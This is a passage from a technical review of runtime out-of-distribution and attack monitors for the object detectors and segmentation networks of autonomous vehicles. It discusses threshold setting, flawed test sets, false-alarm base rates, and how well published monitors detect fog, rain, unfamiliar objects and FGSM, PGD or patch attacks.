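| Nearest neighbours | layers | image or box | no | storing and searching the training features |
| On-off patterns (Cheng and colleagues) | one ReLU layer | each classification; possibly each cell in YOLO | no | fast look-up, but only about 200 neurons |
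| Flow on sampled activations (von Baußnern and colleagues) | many layers | image | no | training a flow; up to about 0.1 seconds per image on an ordinary processor |
| VOS | layers and the training process | box | yes | new training and new safety tests; little extra work on the road |
| Flow Feature Synthesis (Kumar and colleagues) | layers and the training process | box | yes | as for VOS, plus a flow during training |
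| SAFE (Wilson and colleagues) | layers, and gradients while building | box | no | an attacked copy of each training image; a small network run on every box |
| Foundation model (Keser and colleagues) | camera images and the detector's training images | image | no | running a second large network |

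## Choosing natural shifts and setting the alarm threshold

The builder of any of these monitors needs two groups of images to choose and test an alarm threshold: ordinary ones to count false alarms, and abnormal ones to count detections. Street images are hard to sort into these groups, and published results depend heavily on how the researchers sorted them.

### What counts as out of distribution on a street

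A picture of a frog is clearly abnormal for a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, but a street image can mix familiar and unfamiliar objects, such as twelve cars, a pedestrian and a kangaroo. An image-level monitor should raise an alarm for the whole frame, while a box-level monitor should accept the cars and flag the kangaroo, provided the detector draws a box around it. A test set with one label per image can't be used to check whether a box-level monitor flagged the right object.

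There is no natural point at which changing conditions make an image out-of-distribution (OOD). In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened small pictures step by step. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. A tester could reasonably label the pictures OOD from any of these steps onward, and the monitor's detection rate would change with the choice.

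One way to choose natural shifts is to start from the operational design domain, the written description of where and when the vehicle is meant to drive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) does this, using traffic signs as an example. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training images may include too few examples. The network may also have failed to learn a sign despite having enough examples. Hodge and colleagues count all three cases as OOD in a broad sense, but a monitor that compares features with those of the training images is unlikely to flag the last one.

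The written domain also determines which differences a monitor should ignore. Feng, Ng and Easwaran point out in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) that a vehicle maker may require a monitor not to treat a change from town to countryside as OOD. They expect unfamiliar backgrounds to cause many alarms unrelated to danger.

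In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) define in-distribution data by how well a network performs on it. They tested networks that label every pixel, and rejected pixels whose Mahalanobis distance was too large. A data set counted as in-distribution if some threshold kept at least half of the pixels while holding the risk on them (one minus the IoU) to at most 15%. This definition is measurable, but it classifies whole data sets, not single frames, and the two limits were only examples.

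### Unfamiliar images or wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should flag inputs on which the network is wrong, which they call "out of model scope". They treat unfamiliarity as only a stand-in for such errors. A builder can use the same monitor to detect either errors or unfamiliar inputs, but the purpose determines which alarms count as correct.

| Frame | Detector's output | Alarm, judged by unfamiliarity | Alarm, judged by errors |
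|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary street | right | false | false |
| Ordinary street | misses a pedestrian | false | correct |
| Thick fog | right | correct | false |
| Thick fog | misses a pedestrian | correct | correct |
| Street with a patch that fails | right | correct | false |

To measure the gap, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD monitor, one that rejects every abnormal image and accepts every ordinary one. They tested it on 27 pairs of ordinary and abnormal image sets with two classifiers each, for 54 combinations in total. A third of the abnormal sets contained new classes, a third altered conditions such as blur, and a third attacks. With new classes, the monitor caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors in the median case, because the classifier also made errors on ordinary images. With altered conditions and attacks, the monitor caught a smaller share and also rejected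 many correct answers.

These shares depend on how many abnormal images the test contains. For example, a network might be wrong on 6% of ordinary images and on every image of a new class. If half of the test images show new classes, a perfect OOD monitor catches 94% of the errors. If only one in a hundred shows a new class, it catches 14%, because most errors occur on ordinary images. Images from real roads are much closer to the second case, so the argument is stronger in practice than the experiment suggests.

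The ranking of six real monitors also depended on whether the task was to catch the network's errors or to recognise OOD images. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at recognising OOD images. Guérin and colleagues raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% by leaving out the training images that the network had misclassified. The share of alarms that pointed to a real error stayed at 68%. Builders of any of the monitors described above can leave out misclassified images with almost no extra effort.

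Hodge and colleagues stress that safety claims hold only within the operational design domain, so it is reasonable to flag unfamiliar inputs even when the detector's output is right. If a detector finds every pedestrian in a kind of fog that nobody tested, the maker still has no evidence that it will find the next one.

Attacks provide another reason not to score alarms by detector errors. A patch may fail to fool the detector at 30 metres but succeed at 15. An alarm at 30 metres would then count as false, although it would be the most useful one during the vehicle's approach.

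Errors are also harder to define for a detector than for a classifier. In a frame with 30 objects, the detector will often miss a distant car or draw a box with an IoU of 0.48, just below the common cutoff of 0.5. If these count as errors, nearly every crowded frame should raise an alarm, so the test needs a rule for which errors matter, such as missing a person in the vehicle's path. Labels based on errors also change whenever the maker retrains the detector, while labels based on conditions such as fog do not.

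According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes between monitoring a network's input, its output, and its internal representation of the situation. A road test can make a similar distinction by recording whether each frame fits the written domain and, separately, whether the detector made an error that matters. The results then still include attacks that cause no error, but distinguish them from dangerous ones.

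### The usual test pairs and their traps

The easiest way to test a monitor on natural shift is to build it on one driving data set and run it on another. Henriksson and colleagues used networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on KITTI-360, BDD100K and A2D2. These sets differ from Cityscapes in location, camera or labelling rules, and often in more than one. The images also differ in shape, at 2,048 by 1,024 pixels in Cityscapes and 1,408 by 376 in KITTI-360.

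A monitor can therefore separate two data sets perfectly by responding only to the difference between their cameras. This may be why Hashemi and colleagues' monitor gave every image from another German street data set a p-value of 0. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) warns that even carefully cleaned test sets for classifiers also take their abnormal images from other sources, which gives a monitor an extra difference to use. A useful control is a drive with the same camera through a city that is missing from the training data. Cityscapes groups its images by city, so a builder can leave some cities out of training.

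Results also depend on which data set is used for training and which for testing. Feng and colleagues found that a monitor trained on one data set could hardly recognise a second as OOD, while the same design trained on the second easily recognised the first. They also criticise earlier monitors that did well on data from the same source as their training data but failed badly on another driving data set. Their own monitor learns ordinary patterns of motion between frames, which largely removes the distant background, and its AUROC fell only from 0.986 to 0.980 when they changed data sets.

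Adding fog, rain or noise with software solves the camera problem because the tester can compare each image with its altered copy. But a monitor may learn to recognise the filter. Feng and colleagues note that monitors tested on rain had checked single images for unfamiliar textures and had not tracked the movement of drops. Tests with artificial weather should therefore include some real drives in bad weather. They should also report the detector's mAP at each severity so that readers can judge whether an alarm was needed.

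Unknown objects are the clearest kind of OOD input, but test sets often make them too easy to detect. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) criticises the common use of images that don't resemble the training data at all, because such images make methods look better than they would in realistic tasks. If the ordinary images show streets and the unknown objects are in kitchens, a monitor can do well just by telling kitchens from streets. A mattress on the road, filmed with the vehicle's own camera, is a much fairer test.

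### Known objects in "unknown" images

Many studies of monitors for detectors use test sets published with VOS, the method that trains on artificial outliers. The images come from COCO and the large OpenImages collection. None should contain a class that the detector knows, so every box the detector draws on them counts as an error that the monitor should flag.

Wu, He and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* by searching the 1,852 OpenImages pictures with a network that recognises over 500 categories. They found 220 known objects in 104 of the pictures, equal to about 13% of everything the tested detectors reported on the set. A perfect monitor would accept these known objects, and so would appear to miss about 13% of the unknown ones.

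FPR95 is the share of unknown objects that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones. The bad images raised it by 9.85 percentage points for detectors trained on the PASCAL-VOC data set and 5.58 for those trained on BDD-100K, so the correction makes the earlier monitors look better.

For *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) inspected the COCO and OpenImages test sets. They found people or parts of people in 106 images and dining tables, a PASCAL-VOC class, in 142. The labels covered the forks, plates and food but not the table under them. Known classes can be much more common in classifier test sets. *In or Out?* (2023) reports manual checks of 400 random images from each of several popular sets, and in two of the sets more than half of the images showed known classes.

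The opposite error, unknown objects in test data that is supposed to be ordinary, affects the threshold. Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the BDD-100K test images contain unknown objects, and they count 8,129 unknown objects and 185,945 known ones. If a builder sets the threshold to allow alarms on 5% of all these objects, that is about 9,700 alarms. In the worst case, the detector reports all the unknown objects and the monitor gives them the highest scores, so they account for most of those alarms. The monitor then flags only 0.85% of the known objects, and it will miss more abnormal inputs than the builder intended.

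Wu and colleagues also removed unusual examples of known classes, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. This lowered FPR95 from 53.8% to 44.7% for a nearest-neighbour monitor. They recommend reporting results both with and without these examples. Results that include these examples matter more for vehicles, which will encounter odd-looking lorries on the road.

A box-level monitor can't score objects that the detector ignores, even in cleaner images. Montoya and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K drew no boxes on 59% of the OpenImages test images. The published AUROC figures therefore came from the other 41%.

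On the corrected COCO images, a monitor called ViM reached an AUROC of 0.914 with the same detector. Yet it flagged only 3.9% of the labelled unknown objects. Another 1.1% kept the label of a known class, and the detector drew no matching box around the remaining 95%. Not all of these misses would be dangerous for a car, since some of the objects, such as a spoon on a table, can safely be ignored. But a successful hiding attack affects the AUROC in the same way, because the calculation leaves out a pedestrian who has no box.

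### One false alarm in ten hours

A driver would switch off a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate within minutes. At 20 frames a second, it gives an average of one false alarm every second. Even a rate of 1% means one every five seconds. If the maker accepts one false alarm in ten hours of driving, the monitor may be wrong on only one of

$$10 \times 3{,}600 \times 20 = 720{,}000$$

frames. This is still generous for a fleet, because a thousand cars that each drive for an hour a day would give a hundred false alarms daily.

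A hundred calibration images are too few to certify such a rate. The strictest rule they can justify is to raise an alarm only when a new frame scores higher than all of them, which happens by chance for one ordinary frame in 101. A higher threshold may well give fewer false alarms, but a hundred images aren't enough to measure the reduction. The conformal method would need 719,999 calibration frames, each drawn independently from ordinary driving.

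The guarantee would also hold only on average over many possible calibration sets. To check one particular threshold, the tester can fix it and then drive with it. If false alarms arrive independently at a rate of r per hour, the chance of none in T hours is

$$e^{-rT}.$$

If a monitor averages one false alarm per ten hours, the chance of seeing none in 30 hours is about 5%. So 30 hours of new driving without a false alarm would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the rate is no higher than one per ten hours. Those hours must include the nights, tunnels and rain that the vehicle will encounter, and if the tester changes the threshold afterwards, the count restarts from zero.

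AUROC is a poor guide to how a monitor performs under such a strict limit. Suppose the scores of ordinary and abnormal frames follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.95. The monitor then detects 75% of abnormal frames at a false alarm rate of 5%, 50% at a rate of 1%, and less than 1% at a rate of one false alarm in 720,000 frames. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but a paper that reports only AUROC omits the detection rate at the strict limit, which is the number a vehicle maker needs most.

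Some researchers choose the threshold that best separates the ordinary and abnormal images in the test. Guérin and colleagues did this to compare monitors on equal terms. A vehicle maker can't do the same because nobody has the abnormal images its vehicles will encounter in the future. It has to set the threshold using images from ordinary driving and the number of false alarms it can accept.

### Why most alarms may be false

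Even a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of frames under attack, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. If every other frame is ordinary, the share of alarms that come from attacks is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

If one frame in a million is attacked, and a monitor detects 90% of attacked frames and raises false alarms on 1% of clean ones, a million frames will produce on average 0.9 genuine alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in 11,000 is genuine.

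Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms caused by attacks to only 0.010%, while a tenfold cut in false alarms would raise it almost tenfold. For half of the alarms to come from attacks, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.9 in a million. Alarms for fog or strange objects can be useful too. The figure of one attacked frame in a million is only an assumption, but nearly all the frames a monitor checks will be free of attacks.

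Stefan Axelsson applied the same reasoning to network intrusion monitors in 2000, as Erbacher (2022) recalls in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. Erbacher thinks that people in computer security still don't understand how low the false alarm rate has to be.

### When frames resemble their neighbours

These calculations treat each frame as a separate event, but false alarms in video come in clusters. Three continuous minutes of false alarms in an hour's drive also make a 5% rate, but the driver experiences them as one incident, and they may come from a single fault the builder can fix. Tests should therefore count episodes as well as frames, for example by merging alarms less than five seconds apart into one episode.

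The share of alarms that are genuine can be much lower when counted by episode instead of by frame. If each attack lasts 40 frames and one frame in a million is under attack, a car meets an attack about once in 556 hours. With one false alarm per 720,000 frames and 90% detection, 39% of the alarm frames are genuine. But nearly all the genuine alarm frames in those 556 hours belong to one attack, while the false alarms may be 56 separate episodes. Counted by episode, with a 90% chance of catching each attack, only 1.6% of the alarms are genuine.

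Requiring several abnormal frames in a row before raising an alarm is much less effective against false alarms that persist from frame to frame. With a false alarm rate of 5% and independent frames, the chance that ten given consecutive frames all produce false alarms is about one in ten trillion. If each false alarm has a 95% chance of another in the next frame, that chance is 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or 3.2%. A ten-frame rule then removes little more than a third of the false alarms, and it delays the first genuine alarm by nearly half a second, during which a car at 35 mph travels seven metres.

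Averaging the scores has the same weakness. Over 20 independent frames, it reduces the random variation in the score by 78%. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation fades steadily as frames get further apart, the reduction is only about 25%. An attack on six of the 20 frames, long enough for Apollo's tracker to drop an object, raises the average by 30% of its effect on a single frame. Averaging such correlated scores would therefore make this attack harder to detect, though it would help against an attack that lasts for all 20 frames.

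### The race-track monitor

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes a monitor used on a vehicle on a laboratory race track instead of on standard image sets. The monitor stored which neurons were on or off in a network that produced points for the vehicle to steer towards, rather than boxes around objects. The monitor gave many false alarms, which Cheng attributes to factors such as small changes in lighting during the day. Accepting more patterns on the basis of validation images did not solve the problem. Cheng considered even a 1% false alarm rate unacceptable for autonomous driving.

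The new method allows for small changes when it stores patterns. For each training image, it calculates how low and how high every monitored neuron could go if each value in an earlier layer, or in the image itself, moved by up to Δ. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − 3b, with a at 0.5, b at 0.2 and Δ at 0.1, its value is 0.4 but could be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.9. The old monitor would store this neuron as "on", while the new one accepts both "on" and "off" because the range includes zero. This adds little to the stored binary decision diagram, which can leave out neurons whose state doesn't matter.

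The monitor is guaranteed not to raise an alarm on a new frame if every value at the chosen layer lies within Δ of the corresponding value for some training image. In large networks, the calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones. The guarantee still holds, but the monitor then accepts more frames than it needs to.

On the race track, the robust version cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%. Cheng reports that it detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. But at 20 frames a second, 0.125% still means 900 false alarm frames in ten hours, when the limit is one. Some other monitors gave no false alarms but also rarely gave genuine ones.

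If Δ is 8 brightness levels at the image itself, the guarantee means that the monitor will never flag a training image that an attacker has changed by up to 8 levels per pixel, including with FGSM or PGD. New frames from the road are rarely that close to a training image, so the proof doesn't cover them. But the robust monitor accepts every pattern that the original accepted, and more, so it can't catch any attack that the original missed. A builder who increases Δ to stop false alarms from changing daylight should rerun the faint pixel attacks at each new value.

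## Comparing natural shift with ready-made attacks

Once the threshold is fixed, a tester can run images with fog, unfamiliar objects or attacks through the same monitor and compare the results. The standard benchmarks for monitors cover only natural shift, which Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) criticise in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*. Hashemi and colleagues ran the test closest to a vehicle's object detector, using their interval monitor on Poly-YOLO. The monitor scores an image by the share of neurons outside their usual range.

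### The interval monitor on Poly-YOLO

Hashemi and colleagues used 100 images per condition and set the monitor to raise an alarm at a p-value of 5% or less. They added noise and FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, to ordinary Cityscapes images. The table shows how many images set off an alarm at each of the two monitored layers.

| Images | Leaky ReLU layer | Batch normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|
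| Ordinary (Cityscapes) | 3 | 6 |
| KITTI | 100 | 100 |
| A2D2 | 100 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.02 | 7 | 9 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.04 | 91 | 92 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.06 | 100 | 100 |
| Black and white specks, either strength | 100 | 100 |
| FGSM, 0.02 | 65 | 61 |
| FGSM, 0.04 | 92 | 89 |
| FGSM, 0.06 | 100 | 100 |

At the leaky ReLU layer, the monitor caught every image from the other two data sets and every image under the strongest attack, with three false alarms. At the weakest setting it caught 65 attacked images, and a sample of 100 leaves that figure uncertain. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p̂ measured on n images is

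$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

If a monitor detects 65 out of 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 55% to 74%, so it could miss between 26% and 45% of such images. Even a monitor that detects all 100 could have a true detection rate of 97%, because at that rate it would still detect all 100 about one time in 20.

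The two layers differ by only four images at one attack strength and three at the next, which is too little to need an explanation. Hashemi and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the leaky ReLU layer caught more attacks because it is the last layer before the output, where the effect of an attack should be clearest.

The natural images were an easy test because KITTI and A2D2 were recorded with different cameras from Cityscapes. The experiment included no images of fog, darkness or unfamiliar objects from the Cityscapes camera.

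The mild noise is more informative because it is a rough control for the attack. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, FGSM at 0.02 changes each pixel value by about 5 levels on the 255-point scale. The paper gives the noise as a variance, and a variance of 0.02 means a typical change of 36 levels. But it also describes this noise as barely detectable to people, and a standard deviation of 0.02, or 5 levels, would fit that description much better. On either reading, the noise is at least as strong as the attack, yet it set off only 7 alarms, compared with 65 for the attack. The monitor therefore seems to respond to the pattern of an FGSM change as well as to its size. However, this evidence comes from a single strength, and at 0.04 the noise and the attack set off almost the same number of alarms.

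The monitor flagged images with the mild noise hardly more often than ordinary ones, even though the detector lost objects on them. Hashemi and colleagues write in one passage that this noise greatly reduces the number of objects the detector finds, and in another that it is less critical because large objects remain.

There are no mAP figures for the attacked images, so the 35 that raised no alarm at the weakest setting might be harmless, or they might be the ones on which the attack worked best. A tester can distinguish these cases by recording the detector's output for each image, along with whether the monitor raised an alarm.

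A vehicle would also need a far lower false alarm rate than 5%. If the scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier example, a detection rate of 65% would fall to 38% at a false alarm rate of 1%, and to about 0.4% at one false alarm in 720,000 frames. The detection rate for the KITTI images would probably fall less under a stricter threshold, because in an earlier trial each of the 100 scored higher than every calibration image.

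The test did not include iterated attacks such as PGD, patches, attacks that make the detector miss a chosen object or report one that isn't there, or attackers who knew about the monitor. The result is a good reason to test these cases, but it doesn't show how well the monitor would handle them.

### Weather and attacks that do similar damage

Von Baußnern and colleagues tested a wider range of inputs with their monitor, a normalising flow on sampled activations. Its histogram score averaged an AUROC of 0.723 over eight kinds of change. The best single version of the monitor averaged 0.753.

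Those averages combine results that differ sharply by type of change. The table lists the results for each type, along with the success rate per pixel, which measures how much the change disrupted the monitored network's output.

| Change to Cityscapes images | Success rate per pixel | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 84.8% | 1.000 | 0.1% |
| Image turned upside down | 88.2% | 1.000 | 0.1% |
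| Frost | 30.1% | 0.850 | 59.1% |
| Altered colours | 13.5% | 0.667 | 86.0% |
| One-step FGSM, aimed at "road" | 75.2% | 0.848 | 51.0% |
| Iterated FGSM, no chosen label | 72.8% | 0.574 | 87.0% |
| Iterated FGSM, aimed at "person" | 31.3% | 0.517 | 92.7% |
| One fixed pattern added to every image | 35.9% | 0.568 | 87.8% |

Fog and the iterative untargeted attack both disrupted most of the detector's output. The monitor separated fog from ordinary images perfectly, but its AUROC for the attack was 0.574. Frost and the attack aimed at "person" had similar success rates, 30.1% and 31.3%, but their AUROCs were 0.850 and 0.517. Both attacks disrupted the detector, so the monitor's poor results can't be explained by the attacks being harmless. If the monitor's scores for ordinary and attacked images were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.574 would mean that it detects about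 8% of attacked images at a false alarm rate of 5%.

The one-step attack was much easier to detect than the iterated ones, but the difference could come from the size of the change, iteration or both. Von Baußnern and colleagues allowed the one-step attack a change of up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the iterated attacks only 0.01. The cause matters little to an attacker, because the iterated attack did nearly the same damage with half the permitted change and the monitor hardly responded to it.

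The attack computes the fixed pattern on a different network, without using any training images, and adds it to every picture. It therefore needs no access to the vehicle's network, but it was still almost undetectable.

The flow monitor had a higher AUROC than two baselines in the same study for all eight changes, including the attacks. The usual baseline, which scores images by the network's highest class probability, had an AUROC of 0.000 for frost, meaning that every frosted image scored as more normal than every ordinary one. Poor performance overall therefore doesn't explain the flow's trouble with iterated attacks. Von Baußnern and colleagues say that its false alarm rate may rule out direct use.

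These results are the clearest evidence here that monitors detect weather more easily than attacks, but they come from a segmentation network. An attack on segmentation can disturb labels across the whole picture. Hiding one pedestrian from an object detector may disturb far fewer activations, which would make the attack even harder to detect, though this would need to be tested on such a detector. The fog was also added by a software filter, so the perfect score may partly come from detecting traces the filter left in the image.

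### Sixteen monitors under four attacks

Lorenz and colleagues used four attacks to compare 16 monitors that can be added to an already trained image classifier. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label, while masked PGD changes only one region of the image, but by any amount. FGSM and ordinary PGD were limited to changes of 4 levels out of 255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 8 levels on the small CIFAR pictures. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, each attack succeeded more than 93% of the time.

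The table gives the AUROC of five of the monitors on that network.

| Monitor | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| ViM | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Energy | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |

The zero for energy under PGD is correct. Twelve of the 16 monitors had an AUROC below 0.06 against this attack, which means that in nearly every pair of an attacked image and a clean one, these monitors rated the attacked image as more normal. The energy result fits the earlier stop-sign example, in which raising the score of a false class lowered the energy.

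An AUROC of 0 means that the score separates attacked images from clean ones, but rates the attacked images as more normal. A builder could therefore add a second threshold that raises an alarm when an image scores as unusually normal. This would probably catch these PGD images, but it would catch few FGSM or DeepFool images, whose scores overlap much more with those of clean images. It would also add false alarms on clear pictures of common objects.

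Results for one attack were a poor predictor of results for the others. Energy looked moderately useful against FGSM but useless against PGD, while plain Mahalanobis distance was almost perfect against PGD and close to chance against FGSM. The interval monitor on Poly-YOLO was tested only against FGSM, so its detection rate under PGD could be much higher or lower than 65%. Lorenz and colleagues advise against relying on FGSM and recommend testing every new monitor at least against strong attacks with standard settings.

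The Mahalanobis results also varied by dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has images in 100 classes, the AUROC was 0.84 against PGD and between 0.51 and 0.53 against the other three attacks. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it was between 0.70 and 0.84 against all four.

Masked PGD is the most similar of these attacks to an adversarial patch. It changed a random square of 60 by 60 pixels, about 7% of an image at the usual ImageNet size of 224 by 224. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.90 against it on ResNet-50. The next best monitor had 0.51, and the other 14 were below 0.5. The patch in the example street frame covers only about 0.5% of the frame, so a whole-frame score would be based on input with an even smaller altered share. But a printed pattern that has to work from many viewpoints might leave stronger traces than a digital square made for one image.

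Lorenz and colleagues conclude that monitors tend to do well on attacks or on natural shift, but rarely on both. Their experiments include no natural shift, so they can support only the part about attacks. They also used classifiers that give one label to a picture that usually shows one main object, so the results are weak evidence of how monitors would perform on a street with 30 objects. The study is most useful as a warning about test design, because sixteen published methods, several of them with excellent results on natural shift, failed against at least one standard attack that was not designed to evade them.

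### Two studies of traffic signs

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) covers both natural shift and attacks. Its 79 test sets include new classes, noise, sensor faults, altered conditions such as snow and fog, and FGSM attacks. The monitored classifier was LeNet, a small, old network with about 100,000 parameters. One of the three monitors was Outside-the-Box, which in this benchmark reduced the hidden-layer activations to two dimensions before drawing its boxes.

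The monitors were judged by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if a monitor is always right, 0 if it is no better than random and −1 if it is always wrong. On German traffic signs, the Outside-the-Box monitor scored −0.01 for FGSM attacks, 0.01 for heavy snow and 0.00 for thick fog. It showed no gap between weather and attacks because it did about as well as random guessing on both. It did somewhat better with new classes, reaching 0.23 when the unfamiliar images were Belgian signs.

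The reported error rates need more caution. According to the tables, Outside-the-Box raised an alarm on every sign, attacked or clean. The false alarm rate depends only on the clean images, so it should stay about the same whatever the abnormal images show. But for a second monitor, which tries to reconstruct each sign, the tables give a false alarm rate of 0% in the snow test and 93% in the fog test, while the share of missed images stays at 29%. One would expect the share of missed images to vary instead. Perhaps the settings changed between the tests, or the two columns were swapped. The correlation coefficient would be the same in either order, so a swap wouldn't affect the main finding that the monitors were close to random.

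False alarms also lower performance when each alarm cancels the classifier's answer, as in the tests by Ferreira and colleagues. On ordinary traffic signs, the classifier alone had a coefficient of 0.96, and adding Outside-the-Box cut it to 0.64. The same method caught the largest share of errors in the comparison by Guérin and colleagues, which used other networks. The poor results therefore show that a monitor can perform very badly when someone builds it for a new network, not that the method is poor in general.

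*Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows* (Gasimov, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reports more hopeful results on detecting attacks. Gasimov attacked six traffic-sign classifiers on four data sets with FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD. The main comparison was between a flow that models only the pixels and one that models the pixels together with features from the classifier. Baseline monitors included Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours.

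For features from the first layer, the thesis's own tables don't support its conclusion that adding features severely weakens detection. Across 72 comparisons (three attacks, six classifiers and four data sets), the flow with first-layer features had a higher AUROC than the pixel flow in 39: 15 of 18 on American signs, 15 of 18 on Slovenian signs, 9 of 18 on computer-generated signs and none on German signs. The pixel flow already scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the German signs, which left little room for improvement.

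Some of the gains were large. For ResNet-18 on Slovenian signs under Auto-PGD, the AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.98. One classifier, however, usually did worse with the added features. The negative conclusion fits the deeper layers better, since Gasimov reports that detection steadily worsened as the features came from later in the network. For a builder who usually reads the last layers, this suggests adding an early layer to the comparison, at least for faint changes to every pixel.

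The two feature-space baselines, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, also did well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99 against PGD and Auto-PGD. The flow on sampled activations reached only 0.517 and 0.574 against iterated attacks, but those attacks were much smaller. Gasimov allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 25 levels out of 255 and ten times the limit in the segmentation study. Noise of that size on every pixel is usually easy to see, although the thesis calls the changes visually inconspicuous. A smaller attack might have fooled the classifiers almost as often and left far weaker traces.

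The thesis did not test the monitors on natural shift, so it can't show whether they would also detect fog, or raise an alarm on every dirty sign. The classifiers also received images cropped to one sign. In a full street frame, the same attack on a distant sign would affect a tiny part of the image.

### How well monitors catch natural shift

Monitors can miss natural shift as well as attacks. Keser and colleagues took a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes and tested several monitors that use information from the network itself. The nearest-neighbour monitor had an AUROC of 0.57 for dense artificial fog and 0.42 for artificial rain, while the energy monitor had 0.49 and 0.50. Chance is 0.5, so these two monitors would give a vehicle almost no protection in such conditions, even without an attacker.

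GradNorm, which uses the network's activations and gradients, did far better with weather, with an AUROC of 0.98 for the fog and 0.99 for the rain. Its AUROC fell to 0.45 for unfamiliar objects inserted into Cityscapes images. Keser and colleagues think that GradNorm responds mainly to changes across the whole image, which inserted objects don't cause. A patch, like an inserted object, changes only a small region, so good results with fog are weak evidence that a monitor will catch patches.

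Their own monitors, which read a separate foundation model, did best. The strongest combination used the image encoder of Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, and a normalising flow to describe ordinary features. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it detected the following shares of shifted images:

| Natural shift | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Dense artificial fog | 100% |
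| Light artificial fog | 64% |
| Real snow | 96% |
| Real rain | 65% |
| Artificially inserted objects | 98% |
| Real obstacles on the road | 84% |

The snow and rain images come from a data set called ACDC, and Keser and colleagues included its clear-weather images among the ordinary ones. This makes the snow and rain figures especially useful, because the monitor couldn't succeed just by recognising an unfamiliar camera, as the interval monitor may have done with KITTI. Including the clear-weather images may also explain why real rain was so much harder to detect than artificial rain, which puts visible drops on the lens and which the monitor detected every time.

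These figures are for the best combination of encoder and description of the ordinary features, out of nearly 20 encoders and several descriptions. One of the larger versions of DINOv2, combined with a flow, detected only 30% of the images with dense fog. The choice of description mattered just as much as the encoder. With Grounding DINO, the AUROC for inserted objects was 0.99 with the flow and 0.61 when the monitor compared each image with the mean training vector. Because the best combination was chosen by its results on the test data, it will probably do somewhat worse on new roads.

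The monitor's score also tracked errors. Keser and colleagues ran a segmentation network trained on German streets on images from India and ranked the images by how familiar they looked. The network's mean IoU was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. An alarm for natural shift therefore somewhat suggests that the network is performing worse. This may not hold for attacks, which can cause large errors in images that look familiar.

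Unfamiliar objects are harder to detect when the monitor has to locate them as well as flag the image. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of the labelled unknown objects each method found in three sets of street images. One of the methods was VOS, which trains a detector on outliers generated in feature space.

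| Method | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 2.9% | 39.8% | 17.3% |
| Ordinary detector, every box counted as unknown | 25.5% | 60.9% | 28.7% |
| Detector trained on images with inserted objects | 85.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |

VOS found 16 of the 557 obstacles in the first set. An ordinary detector found 142 when any box around an obstacle counted, so VOS was worse at drawing boxes around the obstacles.

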